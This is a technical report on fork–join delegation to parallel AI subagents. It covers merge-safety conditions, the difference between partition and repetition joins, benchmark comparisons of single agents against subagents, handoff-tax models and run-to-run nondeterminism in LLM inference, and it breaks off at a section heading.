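# Fork–join delegation to parallel AI subagents: when their results can be merged safely

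## Fork–join in ordinary programs and in systems of AI agents

Fork–join is a pattern in parallel computing. A program splits its work into branches that can run at the same time, waits for them to finish, combines their results and continues as a single line of execution. The split is called the fork, and the waiting and combining are called the join. Programmers have used the pattern since the early 1960s for sorting, matrix arithmetic and other work that divides into parts, mostly to finish sooner.

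Products built on large language models now follow the same pattern. *CoAgent* (2026) lists several: Claude Code runs teams of parallel subagents, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor let agents work on several tasks at once in the background, and Kimi Agent Swarm can run up to a hundred agents on one job. One model instance divides the job, other instances work on the parts, and the first combines their results. These branches can return different results from one run to the next, and they can be wrong without any error signal, so it is unclear when a program or a person can merge their results and rely on the outcome.

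### Forking and joining a sort

Suppose a program has to sort the numbers 5 2 8 1 7 3 6 4. A parallel merge sort cuts the list in half and forks. One branch sorts 5 2 8 1 while the main line of the program sorts 7 3 6 4. At the join, the program waits until it has both sorted halves, 1 2 5 8 and 3 4 6 7. It then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers, which gives 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8. The program can cut and fork each half in the same way, down to single numbers, which need no sorting. Used recursively like this, fork–join is a parallel form of divide and conquer.

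The merging step is quick because it assumes each half is already in order and doesn't check. If a faulty branch returned 1 5 2 8, the merge would produce 1 3 4 5 2 6 7 8, and the program would continue without reporting an error.

Conway's *A Multiprocessor System Design* (1963) proposed the machine instructions FORK and JOIN for a computer with several processors. FORK has two successors, so a second processor, if one is free, can start on the other path. JOIN does the reverse, and it must also wait until both paths have finished, which it does with a counter. A two-way fork sets the counter to 2, and each path subtracts one when it ends. The processor that brings the counter to zero has finished last and continues the program, while the other is free for other work. Conway's examples include merge sort. He did not present the idea as new, and a footnote lists the names that earlier machines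 used for their equivalents of FORK. A paper by A. J. Critchlow of IBM in the same conference session also described fork, according to a discussion on the SIGCIS (2016) mailing list for historians of computing.

Many later languages let a program start a branch without ever having to join it. In *Notes on structured concurrency* (2018), Nathaniel J. Smith argued that whenever control splits into several paths, those paths should join up again. One reason he gave was that if a background task fails and the programmer has not handled the failure by hand, most frameworks drop the error. Requiring paths to rejoin is called structured concurrency, and Java has been adopting it. In *JEP 525*, a proposal for Java's standard library, Bateman, Klang and Pressler (2025) give the example of a server that needs a user record and an order record to answer a request. In older Java code, if the user lookup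 fails, the order lookup keeps running with nothing waiting for it. Under the proposal, the failure cancels the order lookup, and the join raises an error in the code that started both.

### Why an ordinary join need not inspect its inputs

Conway offered a rule of thumb for when processes can run simultaneously: the outcome must not depend on how their steps interleave, and the system must resolve conflicts over shared storage. For a join that combines results without inspecting them, it helps to spell out five conditions:

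- No branch writes anything that another branch reads or writes.
- Each branch is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.
- The code of each branch is correct.
- A branch that fails raises an error.
- The merge rule, which is the procedure that turns several results into one, gives the same answer however the program groups the results and in whatever order they arrive.

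A violation of the condition on reading and writing is called a determinacy race. In *Efficient Detection of Determinacy Races in Cilk Programs* (1997), Feng and Leiserson define it as two parallel branches accessing the same memory location when at least one of them writes to it. In their example, a variable x starts at 0 and two branches each execute x = x + 1. Each branch reads x, adds one and writes the sum back in separate steps. If one branch finishes before the other starts, x ends as 2. If both read 0 before either writes, both write 1, and x ends as 1. Such bugs are hard to find with ordinary debugging because they are hard to reproduce. Feng and Leiserson built a detector for Cilk, a programming language with keywords for fork and join. It runs the program on one processor and records which branch accessed which location. If it finds no race on a given input, the program behaves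 the same way on that input, though not necessarily on others, however the branches are scheduled.

Some races are harmless. If the machine performed each x = x + 1 as one indivisible step, x would end as 2 whichever branch went first. Feng and Leiserson report the term "externally deterministic" for such programs. The branches touch the same location, but the output cannot vary because addition is commutative and associative.

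An operation is associative if grouping makes no difference to the result. Addition is associative, so (2 + 3) + 4 and 2 + (3 + 4) both equal 9. Subtraction is not, because (9 − 4) − 2 is 3 but 9 − (4 − 2) is 7. An operation is commutative if swapping its two inputs makes no difference, as with 2 + 3 and 3 + 2. An operation can have one property without the other. Joining lists end to end is associative but not commutative, because the order of the lists affects the result. Averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative. Averaging 2 with 4 and then the result with 9 gives 6, but averaging 4 with 9 first and then the result with 2 gives 4.25.

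The properties a merge operation must have depend on how the join collects results. OpenCilk's *Reducers*, part of the documentation for a current version of Cilk, describes a construct that gives each branch a private copy of the value it is building up and merges the copies afterwards. It merges them in the order a serial program would have created them, so the merge operation only has to be associative, and a list built in parallel comes out in the correct order. If a join merged results as they arrived, the operation would also have to be commutative.

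Bocchino, Adve and colleagues, in *Parallel Programming Must Be Deterministic by Default* (2009), call a parallel program deterministic if every execution on a given input produces identical externally visible output. They consider only variation that parallelism introduces, and ignore variation that can also occur in sequential programs, such as a call that reads the clock. This exclusion leaves out very little in ordinary software, but it matters a good deal later in this report.

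Programmers can test a procedure, such as one for sorting, or prove it correct once, then rely on it in every later call. The condition on errors can therefore be fairly narrow. Bateman and colleagues write, "Failure, in this context, means to throw an exception." A lookup that returned the wrong customer's record without throwing an exception would count as a success. When there is an exception, it gives a reason for the failure. In the version for Java 27, as a code example from InfoQ (2026) shows, the calling program can tell an input/output error from a timeout and respond to each differently.

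### What changes when the branches are agents

A language model produces text piece by piece, usually by drawing each piece at random from probabilities that it has computed. An agent is such a model running in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a file edit. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model receives next, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, a paper on training agents, write one step of the loop as

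a_t ~ π(· | h_t)

where a_t is the action at turn t, h_t is the history so far (the task, the earlier actions and their results), and π is the model's probability distribution over actions. The symbol "~" means that the action is a random draw.

A subagent is another loop of this kind, with its own conversation, that a main agent starts to do one part of the task. The instructions and context it receives are its brief, and what it returns is its sub-result. In the system of *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), the brief contains the assigned entry, relevant document excerpts and instructions on the output format. Sibling subagents share no memory and cannot communicate with each other. Each has the same tools as its parent and can start its own subagents, much as merge sort splits its halves again.

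Xu and colleagues use what they call a synchronous fork-and-join protocol to answer web research questions. The main agent calls a fork tool with one to three written tasks. The subagents start together, each with tools for searching and opening web pages but without the fork tool. The main agent waits until every subagent has stopped, then receives a single message with each task, its status, and either the answer or the reason for failure. It can then search further, fork again or write the final answer. The control flow is the same as in Conway's fork–join, but the conditions that make it safe to join results without inspecting them hold much less well here.

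| Condition | What secures it in an ordinary program | How it can fail with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| No branch writes what another reads or writes | Separate memory, locks, race detectors | One subagent changes a file that another read minutes ago |
| Same input, same output | Deterministic code | The model samples its text, so two runs of one brief can differ |
| Each branch is correct | Proof or testing of the code, good for every later call | A correct run is only statistical evidence about the next one |
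| Failure raises an error | Exceptions | A wrong answer arrives in the same form as a right one |
| Grouping and arrival order do not matter | An associative merge rule, commutative where needed | A model that writes the merged text follows no such law |

The condition on reading and writing fails in ways that database programmers would recognize. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two coding agents working on the same files. Agent A reads a file of utility functions and writes code that calls one of them, f_A, while agent B renames that function func_A. Both agents complete their tasks correctly, but A's stale read breaks the program, because its code calls a function that no longer exists. In a lost update, as in the x = x + 1 example, two agents read the same version of a file, improve different functions in it and write the whole file back, so the later write erases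 the earlier one. *S-Bus* (2026) defines a lost update as two agents reading version v and both committing changes against v, with no fresh read after the first commit.

Agents also leave much more time for such accidents. Yang and colleagues point out that a model reasons for seconds or minutes while a tool action takes milliseconds, so what an agent has read may change several times before it acts. They limit their argument to agents that share state that can change, and accept that the risk is lower where inputs are disjoint. Subagents that only read web pages mostly avoid this risk.

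According to *CoAgent*, current systems deal with shared state by running one agent at a time, by dividing it up so that no two agents write to the same part, or by giving each agent a copy and merging the copies afterwards. For dividing it up, UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of course slides from 2026, gives a test. Let A.R and A.W be the sets of things that task A reads and writes, and B.R and B.W the same for task B. The two can run in parallel if

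A.W ∩ (B.R ∪ B.W) = ∅ and B.W ∩ (A.R ∪ A.W) = ∅

that is, if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. With agents the test errs in both directions. It can be too lenient, because, as the slides warn, "a shared evolving invariant couples agents even when their files differ". Two subagents might write separate files that have to agree on whether a price is in cents or in euros. It can also be too strict. An agent tends to read widely, and if another agent appends a line to a log file that the first one has scanned, nothing in the first agent's plan depends on it, to take an example from *CoAgent*.

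Changes that merge without a textual conflict may still not work together. *CodeCRDT* (2025) had agents write code in a shared document designed so that all of them eventually see the same state, yet it lists such semantic conflicts among the failures specific to language-model agents. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), a study of 2,124 runs of coding agents, sorts the failures of concurrent work into four groups, only one of which concerns shared state and merging.

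A Cilk program with no races and with deterministic branches has one possible output for each input. A set of subagents can produce different outputs from the same input even if a designer removes all interference between them, because every branch contains the variation that Bocchino and colleagues set aside. Two runs of the same brief may search for different phrases, find different pages and reach different answers.

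This is not always a problem. The same paper allows for computations with several acceptable answers, such as grouping the points of a graph into clusters, as long as the final result meets an acceptance criterion. Similarly, two summaries can use different words and both be accurate. But somebody has to state the criterion and something has to apply it, and a task such as "find out why sales fell" has no obvious criterion.

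The handling of errors is the weakest point, in my reading of the evidence.

In the protocol of Xu and colleagues, a subagent counts as successful if the software can extract a non-empty answer from its final message. A wrong answer therefore has the status "success". When a subagent has nearly filled its context, the software tells it to give its final answer at once, and even a guess counts as a success if it is in the right format. The status "failed" applies only when there is no answer to extract. To compensate, the main agent's instructions include the warning "Do not treat subagent results as automatically correct." This leaves the main agent to check the results at the join, and it can also be wrong.

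The merge rule is the condition that designers can control most. A program that joins sub-results in the order of the briefs, or adds up counts, keeps the guarantees of ordinary fork–join at that step. Many systems give up those guarantees for a more readable result. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the main agent is told to combine all sub-results into a single response organized by topic, and not to summarize each subagent separately. This is closer to averaging than to joining lists. If a model summarizes two reports and then combines that summary with a third, each report may not get the same weight as it would if the model had read all three together.

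### Two kinds of join and two kinds of independence

How much a wrong sub-result matters depends on what the join is for. In a partition join, each sub-result is a different part of the whole answer, so every part must be right. In a repetition join, several subagents attempt the same question, and the main agent or a program chooses one of their answers or composes one from them. Java has a close counterpart to each. Bateman and colleagues describe one join that returns a list of all results and fails if any subtask fails, and another that returns the result of whichever subtask succeeds first and cancels the rest.

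Writers on AI agents make the same distinction in different terms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts "fan-out / fan-in", for independent subtasks, with "speculative execution", which runs a single high-stakes task several times and selects the best attempt. *Parallelism Meets Adaptiveness* (2025) calls the second approach "competitive parallelism" and has an evaluator agent or a selection function choose the output. The Java version takes the first success instead, which works well for redundant services that all give the same correct reply. With subagents, it would pick the fastest answer, and there is no general reason to expect that answer to be the most accurate.

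Partition joins are demanding even when each subagent is good. Suppose that a result has ten necessary parts, that each part is right 95% of the time, and that errors in different parts are independent. The chance that all ten are right is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

so about four merged results in ten contain at least one error. With twenty parts the chance of a fully correct result falls to about 36%. To get ten parts all right 95% of the time, each part would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

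Giving several subagents the same question raises the chance that at least one answers correctly. If three subagents are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong with probability 0.05^3, or once in 8,000 questions. Even when the set includes a right answer, selecting it is a separate step that can also fail.

Both calculations assume error independence, which means that one subagent's being wrong makes it no more likely that another is wrong. This is easy to confuse with task independence, which means that no subtask needs another's output or changes anything that another reads or writes. For example, two subagents that extract revenue figures from the accounts of different companies have independent tasks, since neither needs the other's output and they use different files. But if both run on the same model, and that model tends to miss a note saying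 "in thousands", their errors are not independent. Separate conversations prevent one subagent from copying another's mistake, but they don't prevent errors caused by a shared flaw in the model, a misleading web page that both subagents find, or an ambiguous phrase that the main agent put in every brief.

Shared errors make a partition join more reliable and a join of repeated answers less reliable. If the ten subagents of the partition join are always right or wrong together, all ten parts are right 95% of the time, compared with 60% when their errors are independent. If no two parts are ever wrong in the same run, the figure is 50%. When the three subagents that repeat one question always make errors together, all three are wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single subagent would be. If they also give the same wrong answer, their agreement will look like confirmation.

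Real systems mix the two kinds of join. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* identified three mechanisms in the runs where concurrency showed an advantage: complementary work, which ends in a partition join; a choice among alternative attempts, which is a repetition join; and independent validation, in which one agent's work tests another's.

### What counts as a safe join

An ordinary join is safe because its conditions hold, but some of those conditions will usually fail in a join of subagents, so it needs a different standard. In the rest of this report, a join is safe if the merged result has no more error than its intended use allows and the caller (the person or program that asked for the result) can see any missing or failed parts.

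The limit has to depend on how the merged result will be used, because the same error rate can be harmless in one use and ruinous in another. If the ten subagents, each right 95% of the time, each contribute one entry to a list of articles for a researcher to look through, on average one entry in twenty is wrong and the researcher loses a few minutes. If the same ten each convert one module of a program to a new database, and a single faulty module stops the whole program from working, the join fails about 40% of the time. The subagents are equally reliable in both cases, but the limit applies to the share of wrong entries in the first and to the share of merged results with any error in the second.

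The visibility of missing results matters separately, because a system may have good reasons not to wait for every branch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises that when the budget for a group of agents runs out, the main agent should stop the remaining ones and work from the completed results. That is sensible advice, but the resulting report may not show that anything is missing. If it covers nine of a company's ten subsidiaries without mentioning the tenth, every sentence may be true and the reader will still be misled about the total. The protocol of Xu and colleagues preserves each failure in the message to the main agent, but the main agent writes the final answer and may not mention the failure there. For a firmer guarantee, ordinary code can attach the list of missing parts to the merged result.

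## Deciding whether to split a task, and where

Many problems at a join come from how the main agent split the task. If two subagents had to agree on something that neither brief mentioned, the merge rule provides no way to determine which of them chose correctly. Testing a proposed split before running it takes less work than fixing the merge later, and the main agent should consider at the same time whether one agent could do the whole job.

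### Listing what each part reads, writes and decides

The read-and-write test does not cover shared choices, as the example of prices in cents and euros showed. Yan (2025) made this point in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, written for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." In his example, a main agent building a clone of the game Flappy Bird gives one subagent the scrolling background and another the bird. The files don't overlap, so the split passes the read-and-write test. But the two subagents may choose different visual styles, even if both have seen the original request, because neither can see the other's work.

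Testing whether the parts of a task are independent requires listing what the agent on each part will read, write and decide. The decisions that matter are those another part depends on. They are often small, such as a date format, a column name, a function's arguments, or whether "revenue" includes tax. The main agent can make such a decision itself and put it in every brief. If it lacks the information to do that, one agent can make the decision before the fork, or the parts that share the decision can stay with one agent.

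A review of a proposed code change splits well. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes four subagents that check the same change, one each for security flaws, test coverage, style and fit with the architecture. All four can read one frozen version of the code, and each writes only its own report. They share a severity scale, which the main agent can define in a sentence. However, if the security subagent finds a flaw in the login system that affects the architecture, the architecture subagent won't have that information unless the main agent passes it on.

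An interpreter for the programming language Lua is harder to split than it seems. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports a run in which the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. The libraries for debugging and for coroutines (functions that can pause and resume) need access to the core's call stack, the record of which function called which, but no agent provided it. A single agent that wrote everything in one file passed 76 tests that the divided version failed, and 69 of them needed the call stack. The single agent scored 94.5% overall and the divided version 90.1%, but these scores prove little because each approach was run only once and the single agent had twice as many hours. The missing access to the call stack does clearly explain the 69 failures.

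| | Four checks on one code change | Lua core and nine libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | One frozen version of the code | The manual, the program to imitate, and the core's functions |
| Writes | Four separate reports | Separate source files |
| Decides | What counts as severe | How libraries reach the core's call stack |
| Verdict | Split, with the scale in every brief | Write the interface first, or keep these two libraries with the core |

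The set test from UT Austin's slides detects overlaps, so it can't reveal a gap like the one in the Lua interpreter. Someone can find such a gap by checking that everything a part needs to read either already exists or is on another part's list of things to write. In the Lua interpreter, "access to the call stack" would have been on the reading lists of two libraries but on no agent's writing list.

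Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends dividing work by the context each part requires rather than by type of work. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons for the code's design. In one experiment with a separate planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, the subagents used more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on coordination than on the work. The guide gives research into market trends in Asia and in Europe as one example of tasks that can be separated well. Even then, the two briefs should specify the same currency and years, and state which report covers Turkey.

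### What subagents gained on 60 programming tasks

A split that passes the test may still gain too little to justify the extra resources it uses. Lyu and colleagues measured both for OpenAI's Codex, using its built-in subagents, on 60 randomly drawn tasks, ten from each of three difficulty levels in each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent writes a Python library from a written specification alone. In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds an existing program and is also given a working copy, the reference program, which it can run on any input. The score is the share of hidden tests that the result passes.

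In one setup, an agent worked alone. In the other, one more sentence in the prompt allowed the agent to delegate independent parts to up to 20 subagents at once and left it to decide how. Each run ended when the agent declared the task complete or after four hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for the main comparison, always delegated when allowed and started a median of 7 to 10 subagents. Lyu and colleagues repeated the ProgramBench half with two newer models.

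| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents | Gain in points | Mean cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 2.9 | $3.02 against $11.56 (3.8 times) |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 1.2 | $5.69 against $18.32 (3.2 times) |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 1.5 | $1.77 against $5.52 (3.1 times) |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 4.7 | $5.50 against $14.30 (2.6 times) |

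The gains are small compared with the difference between two runs of the same setup on one task, which is roughly 7 points. The largest gain was 4.7 points, but more than half of it came from a single task on which the lone agent did very badly. The median gain with the same model was 1.5 points.

Subagents did not outperform a single agent for the same money. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent scored higher at every budget up to about $23, four times what it spent on average. When the subagents used a smaller, cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, final scores were about 2 points below a single agent's on both benchmarks, and the runs still cost more.

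In one set of 30 ProgramBench runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, only 2 of 331 subagents wrote any part of the program. The others mostly ran the reference program and reported how it behaved, while the main agent wrote the code. So these results are better evidence about forking to investigate than about forking to write.

Among the random ProgramBench tasks, subagents produced a larger median gain on the hard tasks than on the rest with all three models. On 16 tasks that ProgramBench rates as hard, subagents added an average of 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues link the decline to newer single agents checking their work for longer before they stop.

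That decline is less regular than it looks from the averages. The median gains are 4.9, 6.7 and 3.1 points. One task, a network library called quinn, pulls down the last average because the GPT-6.1 Sol run with subagents scored 28.4 points below the lone agent. Without quinn, the three models' average gains are 8.1, 7.1 and 4.9 points. On the ten hard tasks that belonged to the random draw, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points. The decline comes mostly from the other six, where the average gain fell from 15.0 points to 2.9. On several of those, GPT-6.1 Sol working alone already passed around 90% of the tests, so subagents had little room to improve the score. It is too early to conclude that newer models no longer benefit from subagents on hard programs.

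Lyu and colleagues also tried to get the same improvement without subagents. They added one sentence telling a single agent to list the reference program's commands, options and input formats, run each one, record the exact output, and check every record before finishing. With GPT-5.6 Sol this raised the average score on the hard tasks by 6.7 points for 50% more money, while subagents cost 275% more. The task atlas, a tool for managing database schemas, shows the difference best:

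| Setup on atlas, GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden tests passed | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 47% | $2.20 |
| One agent told to probe first | 75% | $3.80 |
| Main agent with subagents | 77% | $31.00 |

A few tasks like atlas account for most of the improvement, since the median gain was only 1.3 points. The sentence improved GPT-6 Sol's results by only 0.8 points on average and worsened GPT-6.1 Sol's by 1.5.

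Lyu and colleagues attribute the older model's gain from subagents to its stopping too early when it worked alone. They read 17 of its solo runs by hand, and every one ended right after one of the agent's own checks passed. On a database tool called skeema, none of those checks reached a working database. This explanation is persuasive for the older model, but across generations the gain was not larger where subagents added more checking. The average gain was largest with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made a median of 15 comparisons with the reference program alone and 17 with subagents. It was smallest with GPT-6.1 Sol, where the median rose from 19 to 56. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that such counts do not show which parts of a program the checks covered.

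A smaller replication used Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on ten of the random tasks from each benchmark, with one run per setup. On ProgramBench, using subagents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. Nearly all of the gain came from three hard tasks, which improved by between 12.6 and 18.6 points. On NL2Repo, the average fell from 94.4% to 90.5% because the agent with subagents left out helper code that the hidden tests import on one task. The two setups were level on the other nine tasks. Opus 5.5 delegated mainly on hard tasks, and its subagents often wrote code without being told to.

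Most of these comparisons rest on one to three runs per task and setup. All the tasks are whole programs, and few real projects come with a reference program to probe. On four hard NL2Repo tasks without a reference program, telling the lone agent to check every example in the specification lowered its score each time. The sentence telling the agent to probe the reference program also made the older model work longer, so its effect reflects both better checks and more effort.

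### When a fresh context repays the handoff

A subagent starts with an empty conversation, which can help by itself because models often make more mistakes as their context fills up. Against that, a subagent knows only what its brief tells it. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, put the two effects into one inequality. Their model describes a task of L steps in a row, with these quantities:

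- c₀ is the length of the task statement in tokens.
- k is the number of tokens that each step adds to the conversation.
- s is the length of the note that one agent leaves for the next.
- ε(c) is the probability that a step fails when the context holds c tokens.
- h is the handoff tax, the reliability lost by starting from a note instead of the full history, apart from any effect of length.

They measure reliability as

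g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c))

so that losses at separate steps add up. If the steps fail independently, the chance of completing all of them is e raised to minus the total. At step t, a single agent carries c₀ + kt tokens, while a fresh agent that takes over with a note carries c₀ + s + k. The extra loss from the long conversation is the attention tax:

a_t = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)

Handing over to a fresh agent after every step beats one long session when

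a₂ + a₃ + … + a_L > (L − 1)h

that is, when the attention taxes avoided add up to more than the handoffs cost.

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that works through a ledger, one transaction per step. They set c₀ = 1,000, k = 400, s = 300, h = 0.02 and g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c. The attention tax at step t is then 0.002(t − 1) − 0.0015. Adding these up and dividing both sides by L − 1 turns the inequality into

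0.001L − 0.0015 > 0.02

which holds when L is more than 21.5. One agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain of fresh agents does better from 22 on.

Handing over after every step is wasteful, though. The best number of steps per agent on a long task is about √(2h/(λk)), where λ is the slope of g. Here that number is 4.5. With these parameters, one long session has about a 1 in 49,000 chance of getting a ledger of 100 transactions entirely right. The chance is about 5% with a new agent for every transaction and about 16% with a new agent for every five.

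The saving can be larger in a fork, where the branches are side by side. One example is four unrelated ledgers of ten transactions each, with the same parameters and one handoff tax per ledger. An agent that works through all forty transactions in one conversation gets everything right about 15% of the time, and four subagents do so about 42% of the time. But a single agent that clears its context between ledgers also reaches 42%, so the gain in accuracy comes from the separate contexts, and Anchan and Sen call the second agent "incidental" to it. Running the ledgers in parallel does save time.

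If a model's accuracy does not depend on the length of its context, the inequality never holds and every handoff is a loss. The small model gpt-oss-20b came close to that case when Anchan and Sen padded arithmetic problems with irrelevant text. Its error rate showed no clear rise up to 63,000 tokens. But in their second test, which used generated ledgers where each step depends on earlier ones, its failure rate per step rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000.

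They then compared one long session with a chain of agents that handled five transactions each, using 100 ledgers each of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. Single sessions got the final balance right on 49%, 4% and 0% of the ledgers at those lengths, while chains got it right on 64%, 18% and 10%. The model had predicted that chains would start to do better at 10 transactions, but the shortest ledgers had 20, so the crossover point remains untested. The estimate of the handoff tax is also imprecise, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

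Lyu and colleagues found something similar on large programs, in runs lasting many hours. In all six comparisons, sessions restarted with an empty conversation on code a single agent had already written improved faster in the first hour than the resumed session did. On delta, a program for viewing differences between files, two series of restarted GPT-6.1 Sol sessions reached 91.7% and 89.3% for a total of $153. For the same money, subagents reached 90.1% and one continuous session reached 82.5%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, restarting did not close the gap on delta, and subagents stayed 5.5 to 8.7 points ahead at equal cost. On a compiler called solar, subagents finished well behind the single agent, partly because edits to shared code broke other features. The study used three chosen tasks and very few runs, so it shows that these outcomes can occur but not how often.

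### The case for fewer subagents and the case for more

Much of the public argument comes from companies that sell agents, which mostly report their experience without publishing the data. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advised business customers to fold many of their subagents back into one main agent. Companies had often copied their organization chart by giving each team its own subagent. A single agent that loaded instructions and tools as needed often produced better results, and often cost less and responded faster. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one unnamed customer measured about twice the speed of its earlier system, and warns that every handoff is a summary that loses detail.

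This advice is mainly about permanent routers, planners and specialists, not temporary subagents for a particular job. Anthropic still recommends subagents when an overfull context measurably harms a single agent's performance, when several tasks can run in parallel and their contexts can be discarded afterwards, or when one agent has trouble choosing tools or handling conflicting instructions.

In 2025, Yan argued more broadly that developers should, by default, rule out any design in which agents act without seeing each other's decisions. Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reported that some designs had begun to work at Cognition, usually those in which several agents contribute information or criticism and only one writes. He still saw little real use of swarms of agents that write in parallel. Cognition's Devin can now divide a large job among child agents, but this took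 work, because the managing agents wrote overly prescriptive briefs and wrongly assumed that the children shared their state. Yan also pointed out that famous demonstrations, such as a C compiler built by many agents, had a simple test of success that most software lacks.

Splitting is easiest to justify for side questions. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a developer who is adding a feature to a large codebase and also needs to know how an existing service handles logins and whether a date-formatting function exists. Neither question requires the whole project's context, and the main agent needs only the answers. In a customer-service example from Anthropic, a subagent reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history and returns 50 to 100 tokens.

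Another reason to split a task is that several subagents can search more sources than one agent can hold in its context. Anthropic reports that this substantially improves accuracy on research tasks but uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the split itself. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic finding that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in its research system's performance, so a single agent given as many tokens might recover part of the gain.

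Speed is the least reliable reason to split a task. Anthropic warns that multi-agent systems often take longer overall because they do much more work. On Lyu and colleagues' random tasks, subagents cut the average run from 27 minutes to 19 on NL2Repo but saved no time on ProgramBench with the same model. NL2Repo's tests check modules separately, whereas a ProgramBench program can't pass any tests until the main agent has connected its parts. But on two hard programs, Opus 5.5 scored about the same on average in two hours with subagents as in four hours alone. A deadline could justify the extra cost in a case like that.

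Little disagreement remains about subagents that only read and report. For subagents that write, Yan's objection still applies when their work depends on shared decisions that nobody has settled, but the gains on hard tasks with Opus 5.5 suggest that the objection is not a reason to rule them out in every case.

### Choosing one agent, a partition or repetition

The following order puts the cheaper options first.

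1. Give the task to one agent, with specific instructions for checking its work. If it stops making progress in a long session, start a new session from its files and notes. If the result is good enough, keep one agent.
2. Otherwise, work out what is missing. Too little coverage, too full a context or too little time points to a partition. Doubt about a single answer points to repetition.
3. Before a partition, list what each part reads, writes and decides. Put shared decisions in the briefs and give every interface an owner. Parts that will need to keep consulting each other should stay with one agent, and if that leaves only one part, don't fork.
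4. Use as few parts as the context and the deadline allow. Each one adds a handoff and another chance of error.
5. Choose repetition if a test, a proof checker or a person can recognize a correct answer among several. Without such a check, compare it with giving one agent the same total budget. In Anchan and Sen's model, a majority vote among many attempts wins only if the attempts fail together less often than one agent still fails after thinking for as long as is useful.
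6. Try the chosen design and a single agent on a few typical tasks, at equal cost, and repeat the comparison when the model changes. On atlas, subagents added 30 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and 2 points with GPT-6.1 Sol.

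## Planning for results that differ from run to run

Comparing two designs on a few tasks is hard because neither gives the same result every time. This variation also makes joins less predictable. If a subagent crashes and the software restarts it, the second attempt may not fit what the other subagents have already done.

### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the server normally draws each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors tokens that the model scores highly. At temperature zero, the server always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same brief should produce the same text every time.

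In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. There were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

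The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it loses each 4 to rounding and gets 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 and 8, and their sum rounds to 1010.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch often determines how its routines group the numbers they add. In an example from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a routine splits a sum between two processors when the batch has one row, but adds each row in a single pass when the batch has four. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but occasionally two tokens have such close scores that the rounding determines which one ranks first.

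Thinking Machines Lab attributes run-to-run differences in text generation to the number of other requests the server is handling, which is unpredictable. It rejected an earlier common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gave results that were identical to the last bit.

Subagents can affect each other slightly even if they share no files. Ten subagents that start together on one server share its batches, while a retry an hour later may run alone, and the change in batch size can change how the server rounds its calculations.

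The world outside the server also changes. A web search may return new pages tomorrow, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists database migrations, new data formats and updated tool libraries. In a fork, the main agent also adds variation because it writes the briefs afresh on each run. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning still affects how well many models do a task.

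Small differences between runs grow as the text gets longer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a busy server, and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. The two versions usually agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most had almost nothing in common, because each new token depends on the ones before it. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of differing, a 1,000-token reply would stay the same about 90% of the time, but a 50,000-token run would stay the same less than 1% of the time. Agents also act on what they write, so a changed search phrase leads to different pages and then different conclusions.

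### Making the server repeatable

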